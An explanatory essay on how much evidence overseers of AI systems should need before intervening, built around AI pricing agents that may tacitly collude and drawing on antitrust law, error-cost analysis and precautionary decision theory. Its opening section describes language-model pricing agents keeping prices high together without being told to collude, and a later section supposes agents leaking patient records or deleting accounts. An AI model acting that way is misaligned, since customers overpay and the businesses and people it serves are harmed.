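# The burden of proof in AI oversight: how much evidence should be required before intervening

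## What a burden of proof decides

A burden of proof is the duty to supply convincing evidence for a claim, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence falls short. The idea comes from courts, which have to decide cases even when nobody can be sure what happened. People who oversee AI systems have much the same problem. When a system does something that looks harmful, a regulator, an auditor or an AI company has to decide whether to intervene without being able to see directly why the system did it. They need a rule for how much evidence is enough and who has to supply it.

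Suppose two hardware shops on the same street each use an AI agent to set prices. Each agent is a program that runs on a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), reads the sales figures and changes prices without human approval. Within a few weeks, both shops have raised the price of the same cordless drill from $90 to $120, and it stays there. A customer would notice parallel conduct, which means similar behaviour by several parties, whatever its cause. It could have at least four causes here, and an overseer would want to treat them very differently.

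The owners may have made an agreement, either directly or through the company that sells them both the software. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids such an agreement, and the use of software changes little. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers said repeatedly in the third quarter of 2026 that the old rules apply in full to conduct carried out through new technology. If the owners did make an agreement, the overseer has someone to punish and knows to look for messages, meetings or a promise.

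The agents may also have kept prices high without agreeing to anything. Each may expect that if it cuts its price the other will too, leaving both worse off, so it keeps its price unchanged. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents doing this without being told to collude. Customers can overpay just as they would under a cartel, but US courts have mostly treated the practice as lawful, partly because they cannot think of a workable order against it. *Regulating Collusion*, a 2022 review by the economists Chassang and Ortner, quotes Judge Stephen Breyer asking how anyone could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. An overseer who finds tacit collusion may instead have to change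 the software or the market, for example by helping a third shop open.

The most mundane explanation is that the shops now pay more for the drill. Chassang and Ortner note that when every firm's costs rise, every firm's price rises too, even if the firms compete hard. If the wholesale price has risen from $80 to $110, an overseer who ordered the shops to return to $90 would force them to sell at a loss.

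Both agents may also run on the same model. Two copies reading similar sales figures can arrive at the same price without either taking the other into account. A shared model could also make tacit collusion easier, since each agent can predict its rival from its own decision rule. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) makes this argument, but in its experiments, mixing different models did not by itself reduce collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents did weaken collusion, though a difference in model size alone did not. A shared model is therefore a reason to investigate further, but weak grounds for finding anyone at fault. If the model is the cause, the overseer should probably take the matter up with the provider (the company that develops or deploys an AI system and would have to answer for it), because the same model may be setting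 prices in many other places.

The price alone can't show which of these stories is true. Chassang and Ortner count a firm as competitive if its price earns it the most it can right now, given what its rivals charge. Suppose each shop sells ten drills a week at $120, and that each dollar off would win it one more sale while each dollar on would lose it one. If the drill costs the shop $110, it makes $100 a week, and any change in price would reduce that. If the drill costs $80, it makes $400 a week and could make $625 by dropping its price to $105. Fear of a price war is a good explanation for a shop that keeps forgoing the extra $225 a week, though the shop may also have misjudged its rivals or just made a mistake. An invoice would show what the drill cost, but the shops hold the invoices and an outsider sees only the price.

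### Who has to bring the evidence

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean several different things. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) repeats an old textbook complaint that "presumption" is the slipperiest legal term except for the closely related "burden of proof".

One meaning of "burden of proof" is the burden of production, the duty to present any evidence at all. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) describes courts that rely on the parties to present the facts rather than looking for them themselves. If nobody brings an invoice, the shops win when the overseer bears this burden and lose when they bear it themselves. Who bears this burden matters most when one side holds all the records, as is usually the case with AI systems.

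The burden of persuasion applies later, once the evidence is in. If the decision-maker still isn't convinced, the party bearing the burden loses. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a 2005 case about parents who thought a school's special education programme inadequate, the US Supreme Court had to decide who bore this burden because the statute didn't specify it. In the passage that JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005) reprints, the Court began with the ordinary default that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims. The default has exceptions, but the Court found that none applied, so the parents had to prove their case.

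The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different people. In some employment discrimination cases, American law requires the employer to offer a lawful reason for its decision, but the worker must still persuade the court that the real reason was discrimination. Similarly, an overseer of pricing agents could require the shops to hand over their invoices while keeping the burden of persuasion itself.

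Both burdens rest on a presumption, which is what the decision-maker takes as true until evidence displaces it. If the overseer presumes that the shops compete, and no one presents evidence that they don't, the overseer clears them. A presumption that evidence can displace is called rebuttable, and nearly all the presumptions that matter in AI oversight are rebuttable.

### How strong the evidence has to be

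The standard of proof is separate from the burden and sets how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker acts. In American courts, a plaintiff in an ordinary civil suit needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Some weightier civil cases, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Chassang and Ortner put the odds of guilt against innocence at roughly 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 for these three standards.

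The odds in question are the ones that hold after the evidence has come in. They have two ingredients:

*odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of seeing this evidence if guilty ÷ chance of seeing it if innocent)*

Suppose the overseer knows from experience that one in five pairs of shops with matching high prices is colluding, which is odds of 1 to 4. The wholesaler's price list then shows that the drill still costs $80. If a price jump on flat costs is twelve times as common among colluding pairs as among competing ones, the odds rise to 12 to 4, a probability of 75%. On Chassang and Ortner's figures, that is enough for a preponderance and for clear and convincing evidence, but well short of beyond reasonable doubt. If only one pair in twenty colludes, the same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 19 up to 12 to 19, or about 39%, which is too low even for a preponderance. Two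 people who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the verdict because they started with different estimates of how common collusion is.

The figures of 1, 2 and 10 deserve some suspicion. They come from a poll of ten federal judges in New York, which McCauliff (1982) reprints in *Burdens of Proof*. The judges who gave numbers put clear and convincing evidence between 60% and 75%, and beyond reasonable doubt between 76% and 95%. One called the clear and convincing standard elusive and unhelpful. McCauliff then surveyed federal judges across the country and got about 170 usable answers for each of these standards. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) put similar questions to 124 judges, mostly from state trial courts.

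| Standard | Odds in Chassang and Ortner | The same as a probability | Average in McCauliff | Average in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 1 to 1 | 50% | 55% | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 2 to 1 | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 10 to 1 | 91% | 90% | 90% |

The averages barely changed in three decades. They also suggest that the middle standard, "clear and convincing", is closer to 3 to 1 than 2 to 1, though the judges in the 2016 survey disagreed about it more than about the other two. At 75%, the hardware shops would lose before a judge who reads it as 80% and win before one who reads it as 70%.

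Many judges dislike putting numbers on standards of proof. Several told McCauliff that proof is a matter of quality, not quantity, and *Legal Standards By The Numbers* quotes a dissenting judge who called trying to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". They may well be right about jury instructions, but few methods work better than odds for comparing one rule with another.

### Two ways to be wrong

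An overseer will sometimes be wrong under any standard. It makes a false positive, or Type I error, when it intervenes against harmless conduct, and a false negative, or Type II error, when it leaves harmful conduct alone. For example, an overseer might review 1,000 pairs of shops with matching high prices, 200 of which are colluding, and intervene whenever the price jumped but the wholesale cost did not.

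| | Overseer steps in | Overseer leaves them alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Shops are colluding** (200 pairs) | Correct: 120 pairs | False negative: 80 pairs go on overcharging |
| **Shops are competing** (800 pairs) | False positive: 40 pairs pay for honest pricing | Correct: 760 pairs |

The 80 pairs that escaped liability raised their prices while costs were also rising, which made the increases look legitimate. A stricter rule would spare some of the 40 but miss more than 80. In Kaplow's account, the stringency of the proof burden determines how errors divide between mistaken liability and mistaken exoneration, and the right level depends on how much harm each mistake does.

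The table sorts shops by harm, not legality. Two agents in tacit collusion belong in the top row because their customers overpay. A court can correctly apply the law in clearing them and still produce a false negative.

A statistical test can be described with the same table. The tester begins with a null hypothesis, a statement assumed to be true until the data contradict it, which here is that the shops are competing. The false-positive rate is the share of competing pairs that the test wrongly flags, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. Testers usually cap this rate in advance and call the cap the significance level. Power is the probability that the test flags a pair that is colluding, here 120 out of 200, or 60%. Dividing 60 by 5 gives 12, the same factor used in the odds above, so a flag from this test is as strong evidence of collusion as the price list was.

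Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the choice of null hypothesis acts as a legal presumption. The burden of proof falls on the overseer if the null is "these shops compete", and on the provider if it is "these shops collude". Under the second null, the provider has a strong incentive to supply data that would overturn it. Under the first, the provider does best by handing over as little data as it can, because a test with little data has low power and rarely flags anyone. Cen and Alur see this danger in a New York City law on hiring software, whose rules call for enough data to make a bias audit "statistically significant" but do not specify which null the auditor should test.

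A statistical test can reject its null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If a shop passes a test based on three weeks of prices, it may be honest, or three weeks may be too short to tell.

### Plausibility and exclusion

American antitrust courts have developed two more standards for cases like this one, neither of which sets a numerical threshold. Under the plausibility standard, a claim may proceed once its facts make the alleged wrong plausible. Under the exclusion standard, the evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the parties acted independently. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff must meet the plausibility standard to get discovery, the right to demand the other side's documents, and later the exclusion standard to take the case to trial. Outside court, they are alternative standards for when to act against an AI system. An overseer could intervene as soon as a harmful explanation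 is plausible, or only after finding evidence against the innocent ones.

Back on the street, suppose the overseer learns that the two owners had dinner together in March, that both signed up with the same pricing company that week, and that the drill went to $120 in April while its wholesale cost stayed at $80. An agreement is at least plausible on these facts, and a claim would have a fair chance of going ahead. (On matching prices alone it would not. Since 2007, as Chassang and Ortner explain, a plaintiff has needed facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct by itself won't do.)

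The same facts do not meet the exclusion standard. Shopkeepers on the same street do have dinner together, and the pricing company may have been running an offer that week. More seriously, two agents that each fear a price war would hold their prices at $120 even if the owners never communicated, and for this purpose the law treats tacit collusion as independent action. The invoice is strong evidence against honest competition, but it does not help rule out tacit collusion. A message from one owner to the other promising to keep the agent's minimum price at $120 would rule it out.

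So an overseer can be 75% sure that the shops are colluding and have very little evidence about whether anyone agreed to it. How much that matters depends on what the overseer is meant to stop. If its job is to stop the overcharge rather than the agreement, tacit collusion no longer counts as an innocent explanation, and the invoices and sales figures may be enough to justify intervening.

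## How the costs of the two mistakes set the threshold

How sure an overseer should be before intervening depends on how much damage would come from intervening wrongly and how much from failing to intervene when it was needed. If an overseer is 75% sure that two shops are overcharging their customers, that may be more than enough to justify asking to see an invoice, but far too little to justify closing a shop.

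Let *p* be the probability that the conduct is harmful. If the overseer intervenes against harmless conduct, the mistake costs *C*. If it intervenes against harmful conduct, it averts a net loss *L*, which is the harm it prevents minus whatever the intervention itself costs in that case. Compared with doing nothing, the expected net benefit of intervening is

*p* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

and this is positive whenever

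*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold, written as a probability. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the same as a preponderance of the evidence. When a wrongful intervention does ten times as much damage as a missed one, it is 10/11, or about 91%, which is where Chassang and Ortner place proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The threshold can also fall well below 50%. In *An Enquiry Meet for the Case*, a paper on decision theory in antitrust law, Salop (2017) imagines a business practice from which consumers would gain $10 million if it is beneficial and lose $20 million if it is harmful. If the chance of harm is 40%, allowing the practice costs consumers $2 million on average. The threshold here is 10 ÷ (10 + 20), or 33%, so a court that required harm to be "more likely than not" would allow the practice despite the expected loss.

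Working out *C* and *L* takes care because interventions have side effects. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) gives the example of CFCs, the refrigerants that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. Some substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Side effects make a mistaken intervention worse and a correct one less valuable, and both changes raise the threshold. Similarly, switching off an AI system that screens payments for fraud lets more fraud through.

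The same rule can be written in terms of the evidence. The overseer should intervene when

*chance of this evidence if harmful ÷ chance of it if harmless > (C ÷ L) × (odds that the conduct was harmless, before the evidence)*

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, the "twelve times as common" in the price list. On the right, the first factor depends on the consequences and the second on how rare the harm is. A rarer harm doesn't change the threshold probability, but the overseer starts further below it and needs stronger evidence to reach it.

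### One suspicion, three possible actions

Suppose a company sells the same pricing agent to several shops in a town, and the overseer suspects that the agents are keeping prices up. About one in twenty such products has turned out to be harmful, so the starting probability is 5%. Then prices jump while wholesale costs stay flat, which is ten times as likely if the agents are harmful as if they are harmless. The odds of harm rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of about 34%.

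The overseer could demand the agents' logs and the shops' invoices. This would waste $1,000 of staff time if the agents are harmless, but if they are harmful, the records would let the overseer correct some of the overcharging and save customers $20,000. The overseer could go further and forbid the agents to raise prices for three months. That would cost honest shops $10,000, because they couldn't pass on increases in their own costs, but it would save customers $50,000 if the agents are harmful. The overseer could also ban the product from the town permanently. Banning a harmless product would waste useful software worth $100,000. Banning a harmful one would save customers only $100,000, because a discount chain will open in six months and its prices will end any overcharging.

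| Action | *C* ($1,000s) | *L* ($1,000s) | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 5% | Expected net benefit at 34% ($1,000s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | 1 | 20 | 5% | just under 1 | +6.2 |
| Three-month restriction | 10 | 50 | 17% | 3.8 | +10.7 |
| Permanent ban | 100 | 100 | 50% | 19 | −31.0 |

The restriction is the best option, with an expected benefit of 34.5% of $50,000 minus 65.5% of $10,000, or about $10,700. The ban would lose $31,000 on average, even though it would prevent twice as much harm if the suspicion were correct. Demanding information was already worthwhile before the price jump, because the starting probability of 5% is slightly above the exact threshold of 4.8% for that demand. An overseer is right to ask for records at that level, even though 19 out of 20 requests will go to harmless companies.

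Passing the threshold only shows that an action is better than doing nothing. With these figures, the demand for information is best up to a probability of 23%, the restriction is best from there to 64%, and the ban is best above that. At 55%, the ban has passed its threshold but is still worse than the restriction.

How much evidence is enough therefore depends on the action being considered. Kaivanto makes the same point about precautions in general, arguing that the cost of a mistaken intervention depends on what the intervention is. In the example, an overseer who applied a 50% standard to every action would pass up two worthwhile steps, while one who treated any plausible suspicion as grounds for any response would impose the ban.

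The dollar figures are invented, and the ranking is sensitive to some of them. If the restriction cost honest shops $17,000 instead of $10,000, the demand for information would rank slightly above it. Manne, in *Error Costs in Digital Markets*, argues that antitrust decision-makers usually know neither the probabilities nor the consequences of their decisions, which puts them closer to ignorance than to risk. That is a good reason not to read too much into precise figures, but the overseer often needs only a rough comparison. At 34%, a ban is worthwhile only if the harm it averts is at least 1.9 times the cost of a mistake, and someone who could not put a dollar value on either may still be confident about whether the harm is that large.

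### Easterbrook's case for a higher threshold

Frank Easterbrook made the best-known argument about the relative size of *C* and *L* in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). He argued that wrongly condemning a practice does harm for longer than wrongly permitting one. If a court wrongly condemns a useful business practice, the precedent makes other firms avoid it too, and its benefits "may be lost for good". If a court wrongly permits a harmful practice, the resulting high prices attract new competitors, who bring prices down again. Easterbrook admitted that this could take a long time, but he still thought markets would limit the damage from wrongful permission better than courts would limit the damage from wrongful condemnation.

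McChesney (2010), in *Easterbrook on Errors*, applies the idea to price-fixing. Each member of a cartel does better by secretly undercutting the others, whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma), so a cartel that the authorities miss should collapse on its own.

Easterbrook's argument affects both numbers in the town example. The discount chain is the new competitor, which is why a ban saves customers only $100,000. Precedent would raise *C* to $1,000,000 and the threshold to 91% if a mistaken ban in one town led nine others to ban the same harmless software.

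Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, turn the argument into a result about standards of proof. They picture a court that finds against a firm if the strength of the evidence passes a cut-off. Each time the court lowers the cut-off, it catches fewer additional offenders for every harmless firm it condemns, because weak evidence does a poor job of telling the two apart. The court should stop where the harm from additional wrongful condemnations equals the harm avoided by catching additional offenders. At that point the likelihood ratio equals

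*(harmless firms ÷ harmful firms) × (C ÷ L)*

which is the rule given earlier, with the mix of defendants supplying the prior odds.

Wright and Mungan compare this cut-off with two readings of "preponderance of the evidence". On one reading, the evidence only has to be more likely to come from a harmful firm than from a harmless one, so any ratio above 1 is enough. On the other, the firm has to be more likely harmful than not once the court also considers how common harmful firms are. Suppose that harmless defendants outnumber harmful ones three to one, and that a wrongful condemnation is twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The first reading requires a ratio above 1 and the second a ratio above 3, but the cut-off with the least expected harm is 6. At that cut-off, the court has to be about 67% sure that the firm is harmful, compared with just over 50% on the second reading.

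The theorem holds whenever wrongful condemnation is the costlier mistake and harmless defendants are at least as common as harmful ones. For the second reading, the one used here, the first condition is enough, and the theorem reduces to the statement that *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*) is above one half when *C* is greater than *L*. The mathematics is hard to fault, and nearly all the disagreement is about whether *C* is greater than *L*. Wright and Mungan assume that it is, and admit that this is very difficult to test. One difficulty is that false positives include things that firms never tried for fear of being sued, which nobody can observe directly. Wright and Mungan also hold the mix of conduct fixed, whereas Kaplow's analysis of the burden of proof centres on deterrence and chilling, where people avoid useful conduct for fear of a wrongful penalty.

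They partly defend the premise. Economists who have studied vertical arrangements, such as contracts between a manufacturer and its distributors, have mostly found them harmless or beneficial. A wrong precedent affects every market in the country, while a missed violation is usually confined to one firm. The stakes are also high in digital markets, where one study put the median consumer's gain from search engines at about $17,500 a year. But that figure is a weak guide to *C*, because it measures the value of having search engines at all, and a mistaken order to change one contract or design would destroy only a small part of that value.

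The premise has been very influential, whatever its merits. Wright and Mungan trace it through decades of Supreme Court decisions, including *Matsushita* (1986) and *Twombly* (2007), which made conspiracy claims harder to bring to trial.

### Does market power correct itself?

Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, accepts decision theory as a neutral tool but argues that conservative antitrust scholars have biased its use against intervention. They do this, he argues, by overstating the errors of intervening wrongly and understating the errors of failing to intervene.

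Baker's strongest evidence is a study of 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. They lasted more than eight years on average, and 28% lasted at least a decade. Antitrust enforcement, rather than internal cheating, ended 80% of them, so many would presumably have lasted longer. The study could include only discovered cartels, so it may have missed some that collapsed after a few months, but Baker cites other work that generally supports drawing conclusions about all cartels from the discovered ones. Even allowing for some bias, an eight-year average is hard to reconcile with the idea that cartels soon collapse on their own.

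The threshold depends heavily on how long the overcharging would last. If the town's pricing agents kept overcharging at the same rate for eight years instead of six months, a correct ban would save customers $1.6 million (ignoring interest), and the threshold for a ban would fall from 50% to about 6%.

New competitors are no more dependable. General Motors, Kodak and Xerox eventually lost their dominance, but only after decades. Firms with market power can also keep entrants out. Baker's examples include Microsoft, which shut out rival browsers that threatened Windows, and a newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, which tried to stop a radio station from taking its advertisers. An overseer who relies on a new competitor therefore has to ask whether the suspect can keep it out.

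Baker is less convincing on how long bad precedents last. He points out that the Supreme Court took seven years to abandon its decision in *Appalachian Coals* and ten to overrule *Schwinn*, which is about as long as a typical cartel lasts. But *Appalachian Coals* wrongly allowed coal producers to sell through a joint agency, while Easterbrook was worried about wrongful condemnations. Only *Schwinn*, which condemned certain restrictions on dealers, was a mistake of that kind.

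Wright and Mungan's more striking example is *Dr. Miles*, the 1911 Supreme Court decision that stopped manufacturers from setting minimum retail prices and was not overruled until 2007. The example is less clear than it seems, because by 1919 the Court had allowed a manufacturer to announce a price policy and refuse to supply shops that ignored it. Well-advised firms could therefore get much of what they wanted another way, and the loss from a wrongful prohibition is only the difference between the best way of doing business and the next best. It is also uncertain whether *Dr. Miles* was a mistake. Baker cites a study of branded consumer products that linked more lenient state rules after 2007 to higher prices and lower sales, which suggests that the old rule had been preventing harm. Wright has questioned how much that study proves.

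Wright and Mungan reply that markets should be compared with courts, and that markets do not have to be perfect to correct errors faster. They also see some irony in critics complaining that the Court has left wrongly lenient decisions in place for decades, since this concedes that the law corrects itself slowly. This is a good point, but it also counts against Easterbrook, because a lenient precedent can spread harm from firm to firm just as a strict one can spread caution. For about a decade, for example, lower courts let makers of brand-name drugs pay generic rivals to delay their products. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that the deals from a single year were costing consumers about $3.5 billion annually. The Supreme Court rejected the lower courts' approach in 2013.

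Salop instead concludes that, because the effects of a legal rule on future conduct are so hard to estimate, it may make most sense to assume by default that the two errors are equally harmful, and to depart from that only for a specific reason. If competitors can enter easily, a missed violation would not last, so wrongful condemnation is relatively more harmful. Wrongful acquittal is relatively more harmful when the firm could get the same benefits in a harmless way, because a mistaken prohibition would take little from it.

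Most of the adjustment in Salop's scheme comes from presumptions about narrow categories of conduct. If conduct of a certain kind is harmful twice as often as it is beneficial, a court should start from a 67% probability of harm. With equal error costs, the firm can then overcome the presumption only with evidence that is more than twice as likely to appear when conduct is beneficial as when it is harmful. The firm can also show that the presumption doesn't apply to it. Suppose an overseer presumes harm whenever competing shops use the same pricing agent. The presumption no longer applies if a shop proves it uses a different agent. But if the shop admits to sharing the agent and shows that its costs went up, it only partly offsets the presumption.

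Gavil and Salop (2021), in *Probability, Presumptions and Evidentiary Burdens in Antitrust Analysis*, go further and argue that mistaken assumptions like Easterbrook's have made false negatives too likely in cases about dominant firms. The evidence seems to favour the critics most clearly on cartels, which are also the closest match for pricing agents that keep prices high together. It is more balanced on contracts between manufacturers and their distributors, where useful arrangements are common and the studies disagree.

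### Which premises carry over to AI harms

Easterbrook's asymmetry depends on high prices attracting competitors, who undercut them and so shrink the overcharge. Competition can't reverse the harm when an AI agent publishes a hospital's patient records or deletes a company's only copy of its accounts, and the loss may be complete within minutes. For harms like these, *L* stays large however long the overseer waits. Even with pricing agents, the effect of competition may be weaker than it looks, since a new discount chain could buy the same software as everyone else.

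The claim that missed violations stay with one firm also fits AI poorly. Thousands of businesses may run the same model, and a fault the overseer misses at one is probably present at the rest. If the harm also spreads from system to system, *L* grows with every week of delay, and an overseer that estimates *L* from the damage so far will set the threshold too high.

Other parts of the argument still hold, or are even stronger. Mistaken intervention also does more harm when a model is shared, because one order can interrupt every business that depends on it. Wright and Mungan observe that courts have often condemned novel practices because they did not understand them, and it is reasonable to worry that overseers will do the same with novel machines. How long a mistaken order lasts depends on its form. A court's precedent or a statute can stay in force for years, while an overseer can lift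 a temporary restriction as soon as the evidence changes. If the overseer in the town could detect and reverse a mistaken ban before it had done more than a tenth of its damage, *C* would fall to $10,000 and the threshold for the ban to 9%.

Most of the conduct that triggers an alarm in an AI system is probably harmless, as Wright and Mungan assume of defendants in court. That affects how strong the evidence has to be, but it does not make a false alarm worse than missing harmful conduct.

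The comparison of costs also changes when people expect to learn more later. Kaivanto describes Arrow and Fisher's 1974 analysis of whether to build on wilderness while its value is still uncertain. If people will know more later, leaving the land alone has an extra benefit, which economists call quasi-option value, that a simple comparison of costs and benefits misses. They can still build next year if the wilderness turns out to be worth little, but they can't restore it once they have built. Later work by Gollier and colleagues found that, when harm accumulates irreversibly and people can learn about it, greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter limits early on.

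"Wait until we know more" can therefore support opposite policies. If the harm is irreversible but the intervention is not, the overseer keeps its options open by restricting the system first and investigating afterwards. If the harm is reversible but the intervention is not, for example because the company would delete the model or go out of business, the overseer keeps its options open by holding back. Irreversible harm is a good argument for a quick, temporary restriction, but a weaker one for a permanent ban if the temporary restriction stops the harm.

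### When it is best to wait and monitor

Kaivanto also works out when waiting for evidence is better than deciding at once. The model comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can pick a signal out of noise. A regulator tests a new technology and gets a score. Harmful technologies score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. The regulator intervenes if the score passes a cut-off. The best cut-off is again the one at which the likelihood ratio equals *C* ÷ *L* times the prior odds of harmlessness, which Kaivanto calls the expected cost ratio.

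When the ratio is very small, the best cut-off is so low that almost any score would lead to intervention. Waiting for the score would not change the decision, so the regulator should act immediately, which Kaivanto calls a red light. When the ratio is very large, almost no score would be high enough to justify intervention, so the regulator should let the technology proceed (a green light). In the middle range, the score could change the decision, so the best policy is to wait and monitor (an amber light).

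The width of the middle range depends on how good the test is. Assume, as Kaivanto does, that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and say that a result is not worth waiting for if it has at most a 1% chance of changing the decision. Kaivanto's formula then gives these ranges:

| Chance that a harmful system outscores a harmless one | Intervene at once if the ratio is below | Wait and monitor | Leave alone if the ratio is above |
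|---|---|---|---|
| 56% (weak test) | 0.62 | 0.62 to 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 76% | 0.06 | 0.06 to 17 | 17 |
| 92% (good test) | 0.0013 | 0.0013 to 770 | 770 |

Before the price jump in the town, the expected cost ratio was 3.8 for the three-month restriction and 19 for the permanent ban. With the middle test, the restriction falls in the amber range and the ban just outside it, on the green side. Even if the agents were harmful, the test would produce strong enough evidence for a ban less than 1% of the time, so an overseer with no better test should drop the idea of a ban and keep the restriction as an option.

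A bad test weakens the case for waiting because the overseer would learn so little from it. Kaivanto argues that people who have no faith in the science will treat the test as worthless, so for them the amber range disappears. A slight difference in how they weigh the two mistakes is then enough to lead one group to favour shutting AI innovation down and another to favour removing every restriction.

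The model's weak point is how it treats time. The regulator makes one decision at one date, and the costs of the two mistakes are fixed, so the basic model leaves out harm that accumulates while the regulator monitors. Kaivanto notes that an analyst can add the value of better information by considering two or more dates.

That charge can determine whether the overseer should restrict the agents during an investigation. In the example of the 34% suspicion, suppose an investigation will reveal the truth after three months at no cost. If the overseer waits and then bans the agents if they prove harmful, it misses the first half of the overcharge and prevents the second, for an expected benefit of about $17,200. If it restricts the agents during the investigation before making the same decision, the expected benefit is about $27,900, after allowing for the $10,000 that the restriction might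 cost honest shops. Waiting without a restriction is better only if harmful agents would do less than $19,000 of damage in those three months. If the agents were leaking customers' bank details instead, nearly all the damage might occur in the first week, and a ban after three months would prevent almost none of it.

Kaivanto's practical answer is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a company tests its product on a limited scale and for a limited time, often about six months. The UK medicines regulator opened one in 2024 for medical devices that consist of AI software. The regulator limits how many people the product can reach, which limits the harm it can do during the trial and keeps the decision in the amber range. An AI agent already at work in thousands of shops has no such limit unless the overseer imposes one, which is itself an intervention with its own threshold.

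Kaivanto does not think the method extends to foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies use to build chatbots and agents. A regulator can list what might go wrong with a device that reads X-rays and put rough costs on each kind of mistake. A general-purpose model has open-ended uses, so nobody can complete the list, and the case for precaution with frontier models has to rest on something other than this calculation.

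## How the people being judged respond to the rule

The threshold in the last section suits a fixed number of harmful and harmless products and a given amount of harm from each kind of mistake. But companies know the rule and change what they launch in response. A company that expects to get away with a careless product is more likely to launch it, and a careful company may drop a useful product for fear that the overseer will mistake it for a careless one. Both responses change the mix of products, so the original threshold may no longer be right.

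### Deterrence and chilling

Kaplow imagines two groups of people. Those in one group can commit a harmful act, which benefits them but hurts somebody else. Those in the other can commit a benign act, which benefits them and hurts nobody but looks similar from outside. Each person goes ahead if the benefit is greater than the expected penalty, which is

*chance that the authorities look into the act × chance that they then find against the person × size of the penalty*

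Lowering the evidence threshold makes intervention more likely for both harmful and benign acts. Some harmful acts then stop being worthwhile (deterrence), and so do some benign ones (chilling). At the best threshold, lowering it slightly would cause as much harm through chilling as it would prevent through deterrence.

In one of Kaplow's examples, a lower threshold raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters only the people who would gain between 100 and 110 from the act, because those with less to gain were already deterred and those with more to gain still go ahead. If the act does 300 of harm, society gains a little under 200 for each person deterred, which is the harm avoided minus a lost private benefit of about 105. If the expected penalty had started at 275, society would gain only about 20. A lower threshold also raises the expected penalty for benign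 acts, which chills some of them. When that penalty rises from 10 to 12, society loses about 11 for each act abandoned, but when it rises from 60 to 62, society loses about 61. So as the overseer keeps lowering the threshold, society tends to gain less from deterring one more harmful act and lose more from chilling one more benign act.

The effect of lowering the threshold also depends on how many people are close to undecided about breaking the rule. Kaplow considers firms that could dump their waste in a river. If dumping is a close call for most of them, a slightly lower threshold will stop many. If nearly all of them already comply, or the penalty is so small that nearly all ignore it, the same change will have little effect.

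Suppose that companies can launch shopping agents that hold customers' bank details. The overseer examines one agent in five and fines a company $100,000 if it finds the agent careless. Of 1,000 careful companies, 900 would each gain $1,500 from launching an agent and 100 would each gain $5,000. Another 100 companies would skip the security work, and each would gain $10,000 and cost its customers $50,000. Under a loose standard of proof, the overseer would condemn 60% of the careless agents it examines and 10% of the careful ones. Under a strict standard, it would condemn 40% of the careless agents and 4% of the careful ones.

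| | Loose standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine for a careless company | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected fine for a careful company | $2,000 | $800 |
| Careless companies that launch | 0 | 100 |
| Careful companies that launch | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fines on careless companies | 0 | 8 |
| Fines on careful companies | 2 | 8 |

The loose standard is better here. It costs society $1.35 million in useful business, but it prevents a net loss of $4 million from careless agents. (The fines cancel out, because the treasury gains what the companies lose.) Yet both companies fined under the loose standard are careful. Someone who reviewed the fines would find that the overseer had been wrong every time, and might well recommend a stricter standard. But there are no careless companies to fine only because the loose standard keeps them away, and they would return if the overseer gave it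 up.

If a careless company stood to gain $15,000 instead of $10,000, neither standard would deter it, so all 100 careless companies would launch. The loose standard would then produce 12 correct fines and 2 mistaken ones, while the strict standard would produce 8 of each. The strict standard would still be better by $1.35 million, because the loose one would keep 900 careful companies from launching without deterring any careless ones. In both cases, an overseer who chose the standard with the higher proportion of correct fines would have chosen the worse one.

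Kaplow explains that the "more likely than not" standard addresses whether people who have already acted probably did something harmful. The best threshold depends on how people would act if the threshold changed, and on how much harm and benefit would follow. It can therefore require much more evidence than "more likely than not", for example when the harm is mild and hard to deter and a great deal of useful activity is at risk, or much less, when the harm is extreme and easy to deter and little useful activity would be discouraged.

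### How a stricter standard can punish more innocent people

In the table, moving from the loose standard to the strict one raises the number of careful companies fined from 2 to 8. The chance that a careful company is fined if it launches falls from 2% to 0.8%, but ten times as many launch. Kaplow thinks this could easily happen in practice, especially where many benign acts are only just chilled. The additional mistaken fines are a weak objection to the strict standard, because they come with useful activity that would not otherwise exist.

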